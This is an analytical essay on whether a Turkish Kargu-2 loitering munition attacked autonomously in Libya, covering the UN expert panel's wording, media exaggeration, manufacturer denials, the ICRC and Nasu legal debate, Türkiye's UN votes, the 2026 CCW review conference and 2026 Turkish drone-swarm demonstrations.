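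In its next report, published in May 2022, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2022) listed "confirmed" arms deliveries since 2011 separately from those it had yet to confirm. The confirmed list includes the Kargu-2 as a loitering munition, names Türkiye as the responsible state, and does not mention autonomy. The Panel's July 2022 corrections do not concern the Kargu-2. The Panel does revise such entries when it finds a mistake. In corrections to its following report, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2023) moved responsibility for a type of transport aircraft from Türkiye to the United Arab Emirates. In 2022, the Panel therefore still held that Türkiye had delivered the Kargu-2, and it had neither corrected the passage about programming nor given further support for it.

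### From the UN report to the headlines

The report is dated 8 March 2021, but its Kargu-2 passage drew wide attention only in late May. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher on unconventional weapons, and the journalist David Hambling with breaking the story. Kallenborn wrote about it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and Hambling in New Scientist.

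The headlines often made stronger claims than the articles. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) reported that it was unclear whether any soldiers had died, but that the UN experts implied it was likely. Aviation Week's headline attributed to the UN an unqualified claim that Turkish drones had attacked Libyan forces in autonomous mode, but Trimble's article, *UN*, said only that one "may have" done so.

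Specialists also made the Panel's wording stronger. The UNIDIR commentary attributes to the Panel a finding that GNA members had used Kargu-2s to strike a retreating column. The Panel had not said who operated the drones, and the commentary omits the Panel's "or". Two years later, the ICRC blog attributed to the Panel the argument that GNA-affiliated forces used the Kargu-2 to attack "without human supervision or intervention". Paragraph 63 can be interpreted that way, but the Panel did not write that.

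### Kallenborn and McDonald

Vincent's article in The Verge was more careful than most. It noted that the Panel had not said outright that autonomous machines killed anyone, and it contrasted Kallenborn's reading with that of Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London.

Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that the attackers used machine learning to find their targets. He considered this important because older loitering munitions such as the Harpy respond to radar signals, which a child does not emit, while software that recognises people in camera images could mistake a child for a soldier. Nobody knows how often such errors happen in real use. He could cite STM's claim that its algorithms worked against targets including a "person" as evidence that the Kargu was a weapon of this newer kind.

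McDonald agreed that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously. "But we don't necessarily know if it was," he said. He noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute any death to a particular weapon. He also warned that some people call every loitering munition a lethal autonomous weapons system, while others never use the term for them.

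Kallenborn and McDonald disagreed much less than the headlines suggested. Both believed the drone could probably attack by itself, but they disagreed about whether the Panel's description of its programming is evidence that it did. Kallenborn's inference is reasonable, because soldiers who have a mode that works without a radio link have good reason to use it when the enemy can jam them, and HAF had help with electronic countermeasures from the Russian mercenary company Wagner. But McDonald's position fits the evidence better, because motive and capability don't establish that such an attack happened, and nobody has published an observation of one.

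### The denials by STM and Demir

STM denied the story in June 2021, as Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported. Its head, Özgür Güleryüz, said that the company used artificial intelligence mostly for navigation and for telling humans, animals and vehicles apart. In remarks quoted by Watts and Bode, he concluded that the technology was "not capable of launching fully autonomous attacks on targets". This conclusion does not follow, because a drone that can fly to an area by itself and distinguish a person from a vehicle already has most of the capabilities it needs to choose a target. It may differ from an autonomous weapon only in that its software requires an operator to approve the strike.

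TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes İsmail Demir, then head of SSB, as saying of autonomous attack, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field." But he insisted that Turkish forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order and never attacked a target they had not identified with complete certainty. He added that even the flight to the target was under human control.

The two denials are hard to reconcile. Güleryüz based his on the Kargu's technical limits, while Demir cited the restraint of Turkish soldiers. Both can be right if Demir meant that Türkiye could build such a function but had not put it into the Kargu. Demir's remark about flight is harder to match with STM's advertising, which has consistently promised "fully autonomous navigation", though he may have meant only that an operator supervises the flight.

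Demir's assurance was based on the rules of the Turkish armed forces, which may not have applied to Libyan fighters if they launched the Kargus. Both men also had an interest in the matter, since STM sells the weapon and SSB owns part of STM and promotes its exports. In the remarks quoted, neither denied that the drones had been in Libya.

### What evidence could settle the matter

Observers on the ground could not have told by watching whether a Kargu-2 was operating autonomously. "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told The Verge. The wreckage of a successful strike provides little more evidence, because the drone destroys itself and any data stored on its computer.

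Investigators could still establish whether Kargus killed people in Libya. The anti-personnel warhead that STM now sells throws out fragments four millimetres across. If the 2020 version did the same, those fragments might be identifiable in wounds or damaged vehicles. Human Rights Watch used similar evidence to identify the bomb dropped on the camp at Dedebit. Such evidence would identify the weapon but not who chose the target. The location of a strike could help a little with that second question. If a Kargu hit something 20 kilometres from the nearest possible ground station, it had probably flown beyond its radio link, but investigators would still have to rule out an attack on coordinates that someone had entered before launch.

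The best evidence would be digital. A Kargu that failed to explode might retain its software and a record of its last flight. A log from the ground control unit, if one was kept, could show whether the link was working in the final seconds and whether an operator had marked a target. Investigators would also need the version of the software that Türkiye delivered in 2020, because testing a current Kargu would not show how an older one behaved. Without this evidence, the Panel's confidential sources could explain how they knew what the drones had been programmed to do, and the people who launched them could describe the instructions they gave.

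STM, the Turkish armed forces and their Libyan allies probably hold most of this material, if it still exists. STM could support its denial by letting independent engineers examine the 2020 software. In the same report, the Panel complained that Türkiye, like Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, had failed to give it detailed answers about arms supplies to Libya.

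## Türkiye in the debate on autonomous weapons, and the systems it is testing

Nobody has shown that a Kargu-2 chose its own target in Libya, but the UN report gave lawyers and diplomats a real weapon to consider as they debate whether the existing laws of war are enough to govern such a drone or states need a new treaty. Türkiye abstained when the UN General Assembly first voted on autonomous weapons in 2023, and again in 2024. In 2026 Turkish companies demonstrated swarms of loitering munitions, including at least one swarm with live warheads.

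### Does the law need to change?

The Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, presented its position on autonomous weapons to the CCW on 3 August 2021, two months after the Kargu-2 headlines. The statement, which Rešlová reprints, first explains that such a weapon carries a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target, and strikes when its sensors find a match. The person who launches it therefore does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack.

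The ICRC asked for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and another on those that attack people directly. It would allow the rest under limits on the type of target and on the area, duration and scale of use. Armies would have to keep these weapons away from civilians and supervise them closely enough to be able to switch them off.

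Under these rules, an army might be allowed to send a Kargu-2 with an armour-piercing warhead to look for tanks in empty desert. It could not send one with a fragmentation warhead to look for soldiers, however good the software was. If an operator picked out the soldiers, neither ban would apply, because the drone would not be acting as an autonomous weapon.

The ICRC said in 2021 that its proposals were in line with existing military practice, since armies used autonomous weapons mostly against military objects, for short periods and in restricted areas. But it also saw growing interest among armies in using them against more types of target, over larger areas and in cities. In August 2026 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General renewed the call for binding rules and warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish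 Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Hitoshi Nasu, then a professor of international law at Exeter, had reached the opposite conclusion in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021). He thought the debate over whether a robot had killed someone in Libya was misguided, and that the important question was whether an army could use the drone lawfully. The law already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. It also requires commanders to do what they can to verify targets, and to call off an attack when they find they were wrong about the target.

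Nasu accepted that recognition software would struggle in a civil war, where fighters may wear ordinary clothes and a farmer may carry a rifle to defend his land. He proposed sending the drone only where commanders expect no civilians and have taken precautions to keep them out. Nobody would then need to approve each strike, but the commander would still be accountable for the result.

These limits protect civilians but not soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, whom the law also forbids attacking. Nasu raised this problem himself. Software might notice that a soldier has thrown away a rifle, but it might not recognise someone who is unconscious or bleeding internally, and an injured soldier may be unable to let go of a weapon. He wrote that using such a drone while knowing it cannot spare these people may amount to an order to give no quarter, which the law clearly prohibits.

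This concession weakens his conclusion more than he admits. Retreating troops often have wounded among them, and a commander cannot solve that problem by restricting the weapon to a smaller area. On Nasu's reading, existing law probably forbids sending a Kargu-2 to hunt soldiers by itself until the software improves considerably, which is close to the ban the ICRC wants. The main difference is that existing law lets each army judge its own software, while the ICRC's rule would forbid such attacks however good the software became.

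Nasu has a better argument on ethics. He asked why a drone that picks out soldiers and harms few civilians should be less humane than long-range artillery, which hits soldiers en masse and causes more incidental harm. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, had reported a similar argument in 2013, that armies might even be obliged to use robots if robots could follow the law better than people. The ICRC could reply that a gunner at least chooses where and when the shells land, but that difference is small if the commander has confined the drone to one valley for twenty minutes. The greater weakness of Nasu's comparison is that it assumes an accurate drone, and nobody has published evidence that the Kargu-2 recognises soldiers reliably.

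He also doubted that a ban would work. He thought weapons treaties succeed only when states share an interest in them and the weapon's drawbacks outweigh its usefulness in battle, and that rules inspired by fear of the unknown do not last. The ICRC had not proposed the comprehensive ban he was arguing against, but his point about shared interests also applies to narrower rules.

The 2021 commentary from UNIDIR raised the difficulty, for both sides, that rules that depend on the word "autonomous" would be hard to enforce. The Libyan case had shown that watching a drone does not reveal whether it is autonomous, and even taking it apart may not settle the question. The Kargu-2 might also fall between categories. It could perhaps tell people from cars but not set priorities or weigh legal principles, and whoever programmed its mission would have exercised a form of control. UNIDIR expected the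 first users to be those willing to accept unreliable weapons, with little concern for the harm they might cause, rather than the rich and cautious states that lead in the technology.

Nasu's approach does not avoid this difficulty. A court that wanted to hold a commander accountable would need to know how the drone was set up, just as a treaty inspector would. The difficulty does not rule out the ICRC's bans either. Outsiders can rarely check what orders a unit received about taking prisoners, yet few people would call the rule against denying quarter useless. A ban could also make it harder to advertise and openly sell a function that selects human targets. STM rewrote its description of the Kargu after a passage in a UN report, although it may not have changed the drone itself.

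### How Türkiye voted

The General Assembly adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

| Date adopted | In favour | Against | Abstaining | Next step requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report by the Secretary-General, with views from outside organisations |
| 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal consultations |
| 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Work at the CCW on the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiation" |

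Türkiye abstained on the first two resolutions, according to the voting records in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* reported that Türkiye had also abstained in 2023 when the First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted on the draft. The totals for 2025 come from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In 2026, 163 states supported the latest resolution, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

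The resolutions required little. In 2023 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect opinions, including those of the ICRC, scientists and industry. The 2024 resolution led to consultations in May 2025, which 96 states attended. Even the 2025 text disappointed supporters of a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called it "a modest approach" because it did not call for negotiations to begin at once. Türkiye's abstentions in 2023 and 2024 show that it would not endorse even a process that might lead to binding rules, but they were not votes against a ban, since neither resolution contained one.

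In 2023 Türkiye was the only NATO member to abstain, while all the others voted in favour. A year later Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania also abstained, as did Ukraine. All six are on or near Russia's western border, and they may have been reluctant to limit weapons they could need against it. Türkiye abstained before any of them, so its reason may be different.

Commercial interest is one obvious possible reason for Türkiye to abstain, since it has an arms industry to protect. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) noted that many of the states that voted against or abstained in 2024 were investing heavily in military AI and autonomous weapons. But the United States, a leading developer of such weapons, voted in favour both times, so having an arms industry does not by itself explain an abstention.

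Türkiye's public statements do not make its motive clear. In a 2025 statement to the First Committee, it called new technologies, particularly AI-powered autonomous weapons, "a matter of strategic importance" and made a general commitment to responsibility. A government could use the same language to support a treaty or to oppose one. The statement also described Türkiye's system of export controls as "robust and comprehensive", but the UN Panel of Experts on Libya found that Türkiye had sent weapons to Libya in breach of an embargo. Export controls restrict who can receive a drone, but they do not necessarily limit what the buyer lets it do.

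Türkiye seems more willing to support general principles on military AI. In November 2025 the First Committee approved a wider resolution on AI in the military domain, and Türkiye probably voted for it. The committee's official record, the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), shows Türkiye in favour of what appears to be this text, with 163 votes in favour, five against and five abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* gives 166 in favour, with the same numbers against and abstaining.

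### The 2026 review conference

States could turn such principles into binding rules through the CCW, but it works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. A group of government experts had to do the preparatory work before the treaty's review conference in November 2026. On 5 September nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described this as a first step towards treaty talks. A shared definition would help with the grey zone that UNIDIR had described, but it would not make the weapons easier to inspect.

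Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed at the review conference in Geneva that states begin negotiating rules. But on Saturday 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, the Associated Press reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

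In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, reports that a clear majority had backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol earlier in the week. To win over Russia and the United States, these states gave up the word "protocol" during Friday night and accepted "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At around two in the morning, the text still provided for negotiations on "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and both had been removed by half past three.

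Løvold is a partisan source and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but the Associated Press also reported that the final text contained no commitment to binding rules. Neither account names Türkiye among the states that weakened the text. As a party to the convention, Türkiye could have blocked it and evidently did not. It had little reason to, since the text places no new limit on the weapons Türkiye is developing.

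The outcome supports Nasu's prediction that a treaty would fail without a shared interest among states, but it is weaker evidence about whether a treaty would be useful. Most countries at the conference wanted one, and Løvold concludes that they will now have to pursue it outside the CCW. They could do so without Russia's consent, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it. Türkiye's abstentions suggest it would not be among the first to join.

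### The swarms at Ateş Serbest

In October 2026, while diplomats were preparing for Geneva, the Turkish armed forces held an exercise called Ateş Serbest ("Fire at Will") at a range in Polatlı, near Ankara. STM showed a swarm of 20 Kargus, and Baykar, the maker of the TB2, showed 20 Sivrisineks ("mosquitoes"), a new loitering munition launched from a catapult. The Turkish defence news site Savunma Günlüğü described the two demonstrations in *Kargular Sürü Halinde Saldırdı, Hedefleri İmha Etti!* (2026) and *Otonom Sürü Zekasıyla Kusursuz İmha* (2026).

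| Function | Kargu swarm | Sivrisinek swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | Autonomous take-off and flight to the target area | Mission described as "fully autonomous" |
| Finding targets | The drones detected and classified targets | On-board AI software for recognising targets |
| Sharing out targets | The drones shared targets and split into two groups of ten | Ten munitions left the swarm to strike |
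| Firing | Simultaneous strikes with live anti-personnel warheads, called an "autonomous attack" | The ten hit "designated" targets |
| Human role | One operator controlled the swarm | Soldiers program it before launch; the design minimises dependence on an operator |

Both articles are promotional in tone and probably rely on what the companies told the site. Their claims of perfect accuracy come from a demonstration for senior visitors, where the defence minister and the chief of the general staff watched the Kargus. STM had already flown 20 Kargus with live warheads in May at another exercise, EFES-2026, and the site called that a world first for an international exercise.

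The Kargus reportedly did much more than fly autonomously. The scenario began when enemy soldiers were detected on foot. The swarm then took off, and the drones exchanged data in real time under what the article calls a "distributed control architecture", in which no single drone directs the rest. They detected, classified and shared targets among themselves. The Turkish word for "sharing" could mean passing on information or dividing up the targets. Dividing them up would be a larger step towards letting machines select whom to attack.

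The article describes an autonomous attack "under the control of a single operator", which could mean several things. The operator might have approved every target before any drone dived, given one order for the whole group after seeing a picture of the area, or only launched the swarm and watched. In the last case, the Kargus would have been autonomous weapons. In the second case, that would depend on whether the operator had seen and accepted the particular targets. The site says that the drones destroyed "designated" targets but does not make clear who designated them.

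One person would struggle to judge 20 targets individually during a simultaneous attack, though the operator could have approved them beforehand while the drones circled. The more drones one person controls, the less time they have to check each target, and approval can become a formality. This is a reason to treat claims of "man-in-the-loop" control over a swarm with caution, even where they are literally true.

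In January 2026, when STM announced its first Kargu sale in Europe, it said that detection as well as attack was "entirely under operator control". Nine months later, according to Savunma Günlüğü, the drones did the detecting. Both descriptions can be accurate if the export version has different software or if the operator supervised the detection, but a buyer could not tell from the public descriptions which explanation applies.

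The choice of warhead also matters for the legal argument. In 2021 the ICRC could say that banning autonomous weapons aimed at people would fit current practice. The Kargu scenario was an attack on people, using warheads made for that purpose. If no operator chose the targets, the Turkish forces were rehearsing the use that the ICRC most wants to prohibit. Nasu's test is no easier to apply. Commanders can keep civilians off a firing range, but the targets there cannot be wounded or surrender, so a perfect score would not show whether the software would spare a wounded soldier.

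### Sivrisinek's buyer and Kızılelma

Savunma Günlüğü describes the Sivrisinek's attack less specifically but claims more autonomy for it, calling its operation "fully autonomous". It also lists visual positioning, which can help an aircraft navigate when satellite signals are jammed. The munition has a video link, so an operator could watch and perhaps approve a strike. Soldiers can use it together with the TB2 and Baykar's larger drones. Baykar first showed it in April 2026, and by October it had entered service with Azerbaijan's army.

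Much less is public about how Baykar's Kızılelma, a jet-powered unmanned combat aircraft, will decide when to fire. Savunma Günlüğü's *Türkiye'nin İnsansız Savaş Uçakları* (2026) describes it as "AI-supported" and able to attack air and ground targets, alone or potentially alongside crewed fighters. "AI-supported" could refer to flying, finding targets or choosing when to fire. The article is weak evidence, since its byline is "Savunma Günlüğü Otomasyon" (automation). If the aircraft flies with crewed jets, a nearby pilot could approve its shots, but flying together doesn't guarantee that.

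The clearest official assurance about human control in the Turkish forces is still İsmail Demir's statement to journalists in 2021 that they had a clear procedure for giving the final order. He said this before the swarm demonstrations of 2026, and a statement to journalists is easier to abandon than a published rule. Azerbaijan, which now has the Sivrisinek, would follow its own procedures.
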